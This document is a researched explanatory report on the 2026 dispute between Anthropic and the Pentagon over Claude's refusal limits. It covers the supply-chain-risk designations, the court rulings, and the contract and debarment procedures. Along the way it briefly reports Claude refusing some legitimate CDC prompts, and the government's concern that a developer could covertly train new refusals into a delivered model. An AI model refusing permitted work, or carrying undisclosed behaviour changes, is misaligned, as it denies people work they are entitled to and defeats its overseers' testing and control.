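# Disputes between governments and AI developers over safety limits: who can decide them, and what happens when no one can

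## What is the dispute, and what would count as a way to settle it?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, often forbid their customers certain uses of those models. A customer who dislikes the terms can buy from someone else. A government can do that too, but unlike an ordinary customer, it can also blacklist the supplier and, in some circumstances, order it to deliver. When officials want a limit removed and the developer refuses, it is not obvious whose job it is to decide who is right.

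The main case is the conflict of 2026 between Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon; court papers call it the Department of War, after an executive order of September 2025). The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed it every lawful use of Claude. Anthropic refused two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The government then designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate statutes. Such a designation is a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier from certain systems or contracts on security grounds. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August 2026 and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September, as Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Anthropic has asked the full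 Washington court to rehear the case. The request was still open on 20 November, the date of Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

### Where a limit can sit

A developer can train a model to decline some requests, and can add software around the model that scores incoming requests and flags or stops those that look harmful. Both are model-level safeguards. They act at the moment of use, whether or not the customer agrees with them, and they sometimes stop legitimate work. In 2025, for example, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to arrange for the work to go through.

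The other way is to write the limit into the contract as a usage restriction, a promise by the customer not to use the model for certain things. The restriction does not itself block those uses, so a customer who breaks it still gets an answer from the model, and the developer can complain of breach of contract only if it finds out.

Anthropic relied on its contract to limit the use of Claude Gov, its version for national security users, much more than it did for the commercial product. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026), in which she ruled mostly for Anthropic. Claude Gov's monitor only records risk scores for prompts. It cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. The usage policy for Pentagon work had fewer restrictions than the commercial one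 and permitted uses including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. It forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Lin called this ban "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see what the military did with the model.

Anthropic cannot alter a Claude model or shut it down once it is deployed. To update it, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before it goes into operational use. If someone in the military had used Claude Gov for a forbidden purpose, Anthropic could have learned of it only from someone else. Most of this comes from Anthropic's own declarations, but the government did not rebut it.

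That leaves training, where the accounts diverge. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, infers from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Gov that the model refuses less than the commercial version but can still refuse a request that contradicts its safety training. Anthropic's opening brief told the Washington court that the dispute was over "two narrow contractual restrictions" (MLex, *Anthropic tells DC Circuit Trump administration violated constitutional rights*, 2026). The majority focused on training instead, holding that Anthropic had "manipulated" the product within the meaning of the statute by training Claude not to perform certain tasks (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, 2026). Eric Hamilton, a lawyer for the government, had described the worry at a hearing, saying Anthropic might go beyond raising concerns and "manipulate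 the software" so that it no longer worked as the military expected (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*).

Both descriptions can be true. The contract may place no technical limit on the copy of Claude that the Pentagon already runs, but the supplier could train new refusals into the next copy. Much of the argument is therefore about future deliveries and whether the Pentagon's tests would catch a change that the supplier had not disclosed.

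### The two limits and the case for each side

Some of Anthropic's reasons concerned Claude's reliability, and others concerned surveillance itself. The company told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. It also argued that Claude, if used for surveillance, might collect more information about Americans than its user intended and so break laws that protect civil liberties. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also argued that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and the company told reporters that it opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights.

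Different people should judge these two reasons. Experts can test, at least in principle, whether a model is reliable enough for a weapon, and the answer could change with the next model. Whether Americans should have more protection from surveillance than the statutes now give them is a political question that a benchmark will not settle. Anthropic's position on autonomous weapons rests almost entirely on the claim about reliability, while its position on surveillance rests on both claims. More reliable models would therefore weaken the case for the weapons limit much more than the case for the surveillance limit.

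The Pentagon's argument was about who decides. At a meeting in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. On this view, the law already limits what the military may do, and the president and the officials he appoints answer for how it acts within the law. The Pentagon's objection is that a software company that decides for itself whether to allow some lawful uses takes part in decisions that belong to the government, without having to answer for how the military acts. The argument holds even if Anthropic is right about what Claude can do reliably, because the Pentagon could reach the same conclusion and act on it.

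Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, thought the government's measures were unlawful but granted that a vendor with unilateral authority to restrict uses during military operations "creates a single point of failure". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, led the talks for the Pentagon. He told the court that Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Michael called this an approval role in the chain of operational decisions. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation.

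The executive's question is weak evidence. Michael did not name any step that Anthropic took to stop the use, and nobody disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection to it. Amodei also said publicly that military decisions belong to the government and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The telephone call was an offer to loosen a limit, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy. But the call is harder to dismiss than the question, because an exception that depends on a supplier answering the phone during a battle is close to what the Pentagon said it feared.

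### From first use to the letters of 3 March 2026

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a software contractor, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, an interim ruling of March 2026. The Pentagon moved to Claude Gov in March 2025. There is no record that it objected to the safety limits at that stage. While those limits were in force, a Pentagon security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 the government authorised Claude for its most sensitive unclassified work. In July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

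During talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dated this demand to September 2025 in a later petition to the Washington court, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The company gave up all but two of the restrictions. From December, Amodei and Michael traded emails and draft contract language, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the military off Claude if the Pentagon decided Anthropic was the wrong supplier.

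On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI strategy that required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. That made a compromise harder, since an exception for Anthropic would now be an exception to a policy for all suppliers. Both sides were also arguing in public. Amodei published a long essay that month on, among other things, the danger of AI surveillance and autonomous weapons within democracies. In early February Michael told the press that a company could not sell AI to the department and then stop that AI from doing the department's work.

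Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. That 1950 law lets the president require companies to give defence orders priority. Amodei answered in a public statement on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

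At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline if it ran on Washington time, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He wrote that the company was trying to "STRONG-ARM" the department and was putting American lives at risk, and he threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X, accusing Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of wanting a veto over military operations. He directed his department to designate the company a supply chain risk and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with it. Anthropic was still to serve the Pentagon for up to six months.

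Michael's four-page memorandum giving the reasons for the designation is dated 2 March. Two letters signed by Hegseth and dated 3 March reached Anthropic on 4 March. One cited Section 3252, a defence procurement statute, and the other cited Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Section 3252 letter took effect at once and gave Anthropic thirty days to appeal, but it did not include the facts on which the Pentagon had relied.

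### Choosing, punishing and compelling

In those few days the government did or threatened three different things, and public argument about the case often runs them together.

Nobody in this dispute denies the Pentagon's right to stop buying from one supplier and choose another. Lin wrote in March that it was the department's prerogative to decide which AI product it uses, and that Anthropic agreed. Her interim order expressly left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by ordinary lawful means. Endrias and Rozenshtein pointed to the simplest way, which was to let the contract lapse and go to a competitor. Choosing another supplier ends the relationship but does not settle the disagreement, because each side can still think it was right.

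A government punishes a developer for refusing when it makes the developer lose more than the sale. The interim ruling gives two examples of how far the February announcements went, neither of which has much to do with whether the military can rely on Claude in combat. Under Trump's ban, the National Endowment for the Arts could not have used Claude to design a website. Under Hegseth's, a company that used a Claude chatbot for customer service could not have been a defence contractor.

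The designations are harder to classify, because federal procurement rules allow the government to exclude a contractor to protect itself but not to punish the contractor, and the same exclusion can serve either purpose. If the Pentagon feared what Anthropic might train into its next model, it had a reason to keep Claude out of subcontractors' products as well as its own, and a designation was a thorough way of choosing what to buy. If the aim was to make an example of a critic, the designation was a penalty. Lin viewed the measures before her as punishment, while the Washington majority accepted the Pentagon's account of the risk.

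Compelling a supplier is close to the opposite of both, because the government keeps the supplier and overrides its terms. Hegseth threatened to do this under the Defense Production Act. His statement that Anthropic would go on serving the military for six months and Trump's warning about the phase-out were milder forms of compulsion. If the limit is only a contract clause, an order to supply Claude without the clause would be enough, and Anthropic's engineers would not need to do anything new. If the model itself refuses, the government would have to make the company retrain it, which is a much larger demand.

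The threats of 24 February also rested on opposite premises: that the country needs the product, which would justify compulsion, and that the product is a danger, which would justify a supply chain designation. Hegseth could fairly reply that he offered them as alternatives, and that a tool can be both valuable and risky. But a body ruling on both threats together would want to know which premise the Pentagon believed.

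### Four tests for a way to settle it

An adjudication mechanism is a procedure in which an independent body hears both sides, applies a known standard and gives a binding decision in time to matter. A court, board or contract procedure can meet some parts of this definition and fail others. It also matters which question the body is answering. Lin said in March that the public argument over who should judge the safety of military AI was "not for this Court to answer". She was deciding whether the government's reaction had broken the law, and a procedure can settle that question without resolving the argument about the limits.

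An independent decision-maker belongs to neither party, and neither party can overrule them or dismiss them for their decision. Neither the Pentagon's procedure nor Anthropic's arrangement had one. At the Pentagon, Hegseth made the demand, judged the refusal and signed the designation. Anthropic wrote the usage policy and, under the December proposal as Michael described it, would also have ruled on requests for exceptions.

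A known standard is a rule that both sides could have read before their dispute began. "All lawful uses" meets this definition because it refers to existing law. Anthropic objected that surveillance law has fallen behind the technology, which is an objection to the standard's content, not its clarity. The company's own criterion, that Claude is not yet reliable enough, is vaguer. It becomes a standard only when someone specifies how reliable a model must be for a given task and how to measure that reliability.

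In a hearing on evidence, each side learns what the other relies on and can answer it before the decision. For these limits, Anthropic's evidence would be its tests of how Claude fails, and the military's would be what it needs the model to do and how it would supervise it. Some of that is a commercial or military secret, so the body would need a way to examine material it could not publish. An exchange of letters after the decision does not meet this standard, and neither does a meeting that ends in an ultimatum.

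The remedy must bind both parties and come in time. In this case, Anthropic had three days to answer the ultimatum. It sued in both courts on 9 March and got an interim order from Lin 17 days later. Her final ruling came on 27 August, the day the six-month phase-out would have ended. The Washington decision came 200 days after the petition, based on the dates in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 18 November the government was still asking the full court not to reopen that decision, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

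The two parties have different deadlines. A company needs a decision before its customers leave, which may take weeks or months. A commander who finds in the middle of an operation that a model will not do something has only minutes, which is too little time for a court to rule. To meet both deadlines, a mechanism would have to settle most questions before the military deployed the model.

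## Can the contract itself settle the dispute?

If most questions about a model's use have to be settled before the military deploys it, the contract is the obvious place to settle them. Federal procurement also has procedures for disagreements that arise later, which start with a claim to the official who manages the contract and can end in a specialised federal court. One of these procedures could, in the right case, have decided what Anthropic's two limits meant, but none could have decided whether the Pentagon had to accept them.

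### Bargaining over the next contract

The Pentagon wanted new terms for a new deployment on GenAI.mil. In a negotiation, nobody decides the outcome for the parties, and either may walk away. The Pentagon's main complaint was not that Anthropic had broken the existing terms, and Anthropic did not accuse the Pentagon of breaking them. Refusing to sign a future contract does not breach the current one, so neither party had a contract claim to bring.

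Bargaining can still produce a detailed answer quickly, and here it may have come close to doing so. On the morning of 4 March, the day the designation letters arrived, Michael sent Amodei updated contract language and wrote "I think we are very close here", according to the record before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. But a negotiated answer depends on how much each side can bear to lose, and the Pentagon had by then shown that it could make Anthropic lose much more than one contract.

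The government starts in a strong legal position. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940), steel companies challenged the minimum wages that the Labor Secretary, Frances Perkins, had set for firms selling to the government. The Supreme Court held that they had no legal right to do so, because the government, like a private business, may choose "those with whom it will deal" and fix the terms on which it buys. Congress has since given disappointed bidders some rights, and the Supreme Court held in 1996 that ending a contractor's work in retaliation for speech can violate the First Amendment. But a supplier still has no right to make the government accept its terms.

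Government lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority for his ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic. In the August ruling, Lin relied on *Perkins* to reason that the ban had force anyway, because the Pentagon could enforce it "by quietly declining" to give future contracts to companies that ignored it. The same freedom to choose suppliers that lets the government easily stop using one can also make an unlawful order effective.

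### A claim under an existing contract

The Contract Disputes Act of 1978 governs most disagreements under an existing procurement contract. The contractor sends a written claim to the contracting officer, the official who signs and manages the contract for the agency. The claim can ask for money or for an interpretation of the contract's terms. On a claim above $100,000, the officer has 60 days to decide or to say when the decision will come. If the officer does not decide within a reasonable time, the contractor can treat the claim as denied.

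The contractor can then appeal to a board within 90 days or sue within 12 months in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the United States. For Pentagon contracts, the board is the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals. It is part of the department, but its members are selected the same way as administrative law judges, and the contracting officer cannot overrule them. Either side can appeal the result to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit.

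The contract disputes process is the closest thing in procurement to an adjudication mechanism. Suppose the Pentagon had agreed directly with Anthropic not to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, then used it to analyze location data bought from commercial brokers. Anthropic could have claimed that this was forbidden surveillance and asked for a ruling on what the clause meant. A board would have heard both sides and applied the text they had signed. But the board could not have ordered the Pentagon to accept the same clause in its next contract, and that was what the parties were fighting about.

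Even in the favourable case, the remedy is weak. Boards and the Court of Federal Claims can award money and declare what a contract means, but on a contract claim they do not order an agency to stop doing something. If the Pentagon had used Claude for a forbidden purpose, Anthropic's financial loss would have been hard to measure, since the fee might have been the same. The people with most at stake, the Americans under surveillance, are not parties to the contract. Copyright law would not help much either, because a statute limits the owner to compensation when the government infringes.

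Delay also favours the government. The standard disputes clause requires the contractor to keep performing until the dispute is resolved. The Contract Disputes Act provides faster procedures at the boards of contract appeals, but mainly for small claims, with a 120-day track for claims up to $50,000 and a 180-day track for claims up to $100,000. A developer would also have to discover the forbidden use before it could bring a claim.

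Government lawyers nonetheless told Lin that one way Anthropic could be heard after its designation was to sue for breach of contract. She did not think a hearing afterwards was enough. A breach claim would also have been an odd way to challenge the designation, because the government had used a statutory power that Anthropic said did not apply to it.

### Ending a contract and protesting an award

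The government's contracting officer can end a procurement contract without alleging any fault, which is called termination for convenience. The contractor recovers its costs, a reasonable profit on the work it has done and the expense of winding down, but not the profit it expected from the remaining work. It can challenge the termination as a claim under the Act, but it must normally prove bad faith or a clear abuse of discretion, and judges presume that officials act in good faith.

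A customer that had simply lost confidence in its supplier could have terminated the contract. During the summer, the government told Lin that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts, and offered this as evidence that the company was not being harmed. It also argued that ordinary procurement powers were not enough because they would not address the risk from Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin replied that this concern did not appear in Michael's memorandum and that the procurement rules already restrict risky subcontractors.

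The Pentagon's argument is stronger than that exchange suggests, because cancelling a direct contract does not remove Claude from another company's software. The rule Lin cited as an example restricts subcontracts with firms that the government has debarred, suspended or proposed for debarment, and it exempts commercial off-the-shelf products. So it would not have applied to Anthropic without a separate proceeding, and it might not have covered every product that contained Claude. The Pentagon could still have written an exclusion into each new contract for a sensitive system, which is slower than a designation but does not label the supplier an adversary.

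Of these procedures, only a bid protest lets a company challenge a contract term before anyone signs. A company that has bid or intends to bid can object to the terms of a solicitation or to the choice of winner. It can go to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), an arm of Congress, which has 100 days to decide and whose recommendation agencies nearly always follow. A prompt protest there usually halts the award or the work until the GAO decides. The Court of Federal Claims also hears protests and can issue an injunction, which it cannot do in a contract claim. The only money a company can recover is the cost of preparing its bid and, at the GAO, the cost of pursuing the protest.

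A developer could therefore protest a solicitation that required an "any lawful use" clause, arguing that the clause shut out capable suppliers without a good reason. The GAO would ask whether the clause was reasonably related to what the agency needed. The Pentagon would answer that it needs a tool that works for every lawful mission, and it would probably win, since the GAO gives agencies wide discretion over their own needs and gives the military even more. Such a ruling would establish only that the Pentagon may ask for the clause. But if the secretary uses the power in Section 3252 to withhold information about an exclusion, no bid protest can challenge that action.

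### What Anthropic signed in July 2025

Many of these procedures probably did not apply to Anthropic's largest direct agreement with the Pentagon. The Department of War's award notice, *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), describes it as a "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement". Congress created other transactions so that the military could buy research and prototypes without most procurement rules, partly to attract companies that do not normally work for it. The statute defines them as transactions other than contracts, grants or cooperative agreements.

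The Contract Disputes Act applies to contracts for the procurement of goods and services, so it is usually read as not covering prototype other transactions. The parties to those agreements have to write their own disputes clause. Such clauses commonly send a disagreement up through more senior officials, and the agency makes the final decision unless someone sues. A developer may still be able to sue for money in the Court of Federal Claims under the older Tucker Act, but that court's power to rule on non-monetary contract disputes comes from the Contract Disputes Act. A developer whose agreement falls outside the Act may therefore be unable to ask the court what a usage restriction means without also claiming money.

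Protests are also harder. The GAO generally reviews only whether an agency was entitled to use an other transaction, not the award itself. Judges of the Court of Federal Claims have disagreed about how far their jurisdiction extends.

The agreement also did not oblige the Pentagon to buy much. The Department of War committed only $1,999,998 at the time of the award, about one percent of the possible $200 million. The end date is unclear. The notice estimated completion in July 2026, but Anthropic announced a two-year agreement, and HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014* (2025), a procurement data service's record, gives an end date of 14 July 2027. If the Pentagon had ended the agreement early, the damages would have been tiny compared with the billions of dollars in revenue that Anthropic told the court it stood to lose in 2026 from the blacklisting.

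### When the model arrives through another company

Much of the military's use of Claude did not run through that agreement. Claude reached classified settings largely through Maven, a platform run by Palantir, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. In that arrangement, the Pentagon has a contract with the prime contractor, which has its own contract with Anthropic. Michael's memorandum refers to the terms of service of Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor".

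This matters because the Contract Disputes Act lets contractors bring claims, but not subcontractors. If the Pentagon crossed one of the two limits on Maven, Anthropic would have to complain to Palantir under their private contract. Palantir could sponsor a claim against the government on Anthropic's behalf, but it would be suing its own customer to protect a limit it had not proposed. Whether the Pentagon was bound by the limits would depend on whether Palantir had written Anthropic's usage policy into its own agreement with the department. The same applies when a cloud provider resells access to a model.

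A subcontractor is also easy to remove. After Trump's post, an internal State Department message told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub", according to Lin's ruling. The government can remove a subcontractor without terminating any contract with the developer. It tells the prime contractor what it wants, and the prime contractor usually has good commercial reasons to agree.

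### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

Two of Anthropic's competitors reached terms with the Pentagon in the months after the deadline of 27 February. OpenAI announced a deal for classified systems on 28 February and published part of the text in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", and OpenAI lists three red lines. Two resemble Anthropic's and bar using the models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. The third bars high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scoring.

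The contract language is narrower than the red lines. It forbids using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these requires human control over a particular weapon, the clause does not apply. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires testing and senior review of autonomous weapons but does not ban them. The surveillance clause at first also tied its limit to existing authorities. On 2 March the parties added a stronger sentence saying that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The addition covers personal data bought commercially, which partly addresses Amodei's complaint that surveillance law has fallen behind the technology. But it still begins with "consistent with applicable laws" and prohibits only intentional use, so each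 side could use it to support its case.

OpenAI maintains that a later change in the law or in Pentagon policy would not loosen the limits, because the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. The published text supports this best for Directive 3000.09, which it cites by date. It cites the surveillance statutes only by their year of enactment, which is the normal way to refer to a statute including its later amendments, and its reference to "Department policy" on human control has no date. A court might accept OpenAI's reading, but the company has not published a clause that explicitly ties the limits to today's rules.

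The published contract language does not specify who decides whether a particular use violates a limit. OpenAI said it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, "as with any contract". That is doubtful under standard federal terms, which require the contractor to keep performing during a dispute, though an individually negotiated agreement can provide otherwise. Termination would also end the supply without settling whether the government had broken the terms.

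OpenAI's real protection is technical. It says that it keeps "full discretion" over its safety software, runs the models only in the cloud and involves its own security-cleared staff. If its filters block a request, the Pentagon has to complain, whereas under Anthropic's contractual limit the developer would have had to. When no outside body can rule in time, the party that acts first usually gets its way, so this difference may matter more than the wording of the limits. OpenAI's arrangement is also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, since a supplier that can update its filters during a deployment can interfere more directly than one that cannot touch the model at all.

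It is unclear how much OpenAI will use that discretion. In an internal memo that reached the press, Amodei dismissed the reported safety layer as "safety theater", though he was writing about a rival hours after losing the Pentagon's business. Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to records The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. If a contract set a maximum refusal rate, a contracting officer or a board could decide whether the developer had exceeded it, but a developer whose safeguard stopped too many requests would be in breach.

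Google's terms, as reported, leave less room for argument. They come from an article in The Information that cited one person familiar with the deal. Reuters, whose account the Jerusalem Post carried, could not verify the article. The April 2026 agreement reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose", but also states that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, and the agreement gives it no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".

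If Google and the Pentagon disagree about a lawful use, the Pentagon decides. Google could perhaps still argue that a use was unlawful, but it would need to know about the use and find a forum to hear the claim. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly criticised the deal for relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" (quoted in Axios, *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). The wording partly supports him, since the deal's "should not" is weaker than the "shall not" in OpenAI's text.

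On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, for "lawful operational use" on classified networks (Valinsky, 2026, *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic*). Two of the seven, Nvidia and Reflection, work on open models, which customers can inspect and modify themselves. A supplier has little technical control over such a model after delivery, so any limit it wants has to be in the contract or licence. The full terms of most of these deals are not public. The Intercept had to sue for its records on the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

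### A clause for civilian agencies

Hegseth's January memorandum binds only the Pentagon, but the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing schedules used by agencies across the government, proposed a similar rule for all of them. Its draft clause of 6 March 2026, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was to go into all GSA solicitations and contracts for AI. The clause required the vendor to grant the government an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license", as quoted in ARI's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), a letter of objection to the agency. The licence covered "any lawful Government purpose". The clause would also have overridden the seller's own commercial terms on AI, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) explained. A usage restriction like Anthropic's would have had no effect in such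 a contract, so a board would have had no restriction to interpret.

GSA published a narrower version on 17 June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), it pulls back from the sweeping licence and requires the government to give the contractor written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating for cause. The clause would bind contractors only if GSA finalises it (Venable, *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, 2026), and it was still a proposal on 20 July, when Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins published *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). The notice requirement would give a developer a statement of the complaint before the penalty, which Anthropic did not get in February. But it applies to termination for cause, and an agency that does not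 want to explain itself can usually terminate for convenience.

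## What hearing does a company get before it is blacklisted?

Federal law has long given contractors notice and a chance to answer before they are excluded from future government work, a much larger penalty than losing one contract. The usual procedure is debarment, in which the company gets written reasons and 30 days to reply before the final decision. Section 4713 gives a supplier the same 30 days but lets the agency postpone them in an emergency. Section 3252 gives the supplier no right of reply, and no set procedure governs an order from the president to stop using a product. The government used all of these except debarment against Anthropic in less than a week.

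| | Suspension or debarment | Section 3252 | Section 4713 | Presidential directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Misconduct or another serious cause: "adequate evidence" to suspend, more likely than not to debar | Risk of sabotage or subversion by "an adversary"; exclusion is necessary and nothing less intrusive is reasonably available | Risk of sabotage or manipulation by "any person"; the same findings on necessity and less intrusive measures | No statute sets one |
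| Steps beforehand | Review by the agency's debarring official | Consultation with officials, written determination, notice to Congress | Joint recommendation by two senior officials, notice to the supplier, written determination, notice to Congress | None |
| Notice and reply | Written reasons, 30 days to reply and a hearing on disputed facts, though a temporary ban can start first | None in the statute | Notice and 30 days to reply before the decision, unless the agency finds an urgent need to act | None |
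| Reach | New contracts across the executive branch | The Pentagon's national security systems, including subcontracts | Information technology bought by the agency that makes the decision, including subcontracts | Every federal agency |
| Court | Federal district court | Federal district court, with a limit on review if the Pentagon withholds its reasons | The appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), within 60 days | Federal district court, in a suit against the agencies |

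### The ordinary way to exclude a contractor

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government purchasing, lets an agency debar a company, usually for no more than three years. Most of the grounds are forms of misconduct, such as fraud, bribery, tax evasion or a serious breach of an earlier contract. The agency can also debar a company for any other cause so serious that it makes the company an irresponsible supplier. Unless a court has already ruled against the company, the agency has to show that the cause more likely than not exists.

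The company can answer the notice in writing or in person. If its answer raises a genuine dispute about important facts, the agency normally has to hold a hearing, where the company can bring a lawyer, call witnesses and question the agency's witnesses. The official who decides works for the agency but is usually not the person who negotiated the contract. A company that loses can sue in federal district court under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful or arbitrary agency decisions.

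Even under this procedure, the penalty can come before the hearing. A company cannot win new federal contracts while a proposed debarment is pending. An agency can also suspend a company before hearing from it if there is adequate evidence of misconduct and an immediate need to protect the government.

The Pentagon could therefore have shut Anthropic out of new contracts almost at once and held the hearing later. It would have had difficulty finding a ground, because its main complaint was not a breach of contract. It would probably have had to use the catch-all ground and persuade a debarring official that its loss of trust in Anthropic made the company irresponsible. Debarment would also have left existing contracts running unless the agency decided otherwise.

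### How the two definitions differ

Section 3252 of the U.S. Code (*Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*) defines supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. The adversary's act must aim to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system, or have that effect.

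Section 4713 (*Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*) has a similarly worded definition. The threat can come from "any person", who might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how it works.

The most obvious change is from "an adversary", which Section 3252 does not define, to "any person". The change from "subvert" and "degrade" to "manipulate" may matter just as much. Suppose a supplier trains a model to refuse to select targets without human approval, and tells the military about it. Calling that subversion by an adversary would be a stretch. But if "manipulate" just means to control how a product works, the supplier has manipulated the model. If the word has its more sinister meaning, as the neighbouring words "sabotage" and "maliciously" suggest, an open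 refusal falls outside both definitions. The two courts divided roughly along this line. Lin read Section 3252 as a law about covert acts, while the Washington majority gave "manipulate" its broader meaning.

The statutes also cover different products. One covers national security systems, which the government uses for purposes such as intelligence, commanding forces or operating weapons. The other, Section 4713, covers information technology in general, including cloud services and devices that contain software. An ordinary payroll system would normally fall under Section 4713 only.

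Both statutes apply to individual purchases. The Pentagon can exclude a supplier from a competition for failing a requirement or rating poorly on supply chain risk, or it can tell a prime contractor not to use the supplier. Section 4713 also lets an agency find that the supplier is not a responsible source, and requires the agency to specify whether the exclusion covers one procurement or a class of them. Neither statute uses the word "designation". An agency that labels a company a supply chain risk in general terms goes beyond the wording of both, although excluding the company from a broad enough class of purchases has much the same effect.

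### Laws written with foreign saboteurs in mind

Congress passed the original version of Section 3252 in 2010. In a report that year, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted in its August ruling, a Senate committee warned that "the globalization of the information technology industry" had exposed the Pentagon to attacks on its systems. The committee worried that suppliers might introduce counterfeit or malicious code. Two years later, the Pentagon's instructions for using the power described the likely saboteurs as "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

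Congress made the power permanent in August 2018, in the same defence act that restricted federal purchases of equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress passed Section 4713 that December, as part of the *SECURE Technology Act*.

The history supports Anthropic's case more than the text of Section 4713 does. The Vanguard USA reported that the company called the section a "statute aimed at hostile foreign actors" in its request for a rehearing. But Congress adapted the 2010 definition, replacing "an adversary" with "any person". Another provision forbids agencies to exclude a supplier solely because it is foreign-owned, so Congress evidently expected some of the targets to be foreign-owned.

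The foreign focus also explains why Section 3252 gives companies no right of reply. A warning could give a hostile supplier time to hide what it had done, or reveal how US intelligence found out. Lin suggested another reason, that foreign adversaries generally have no right to be heard under the US Constitution. Neither explanation fits an American company with a Top Secret clearance very well, though such a company could still employ a saboteur.

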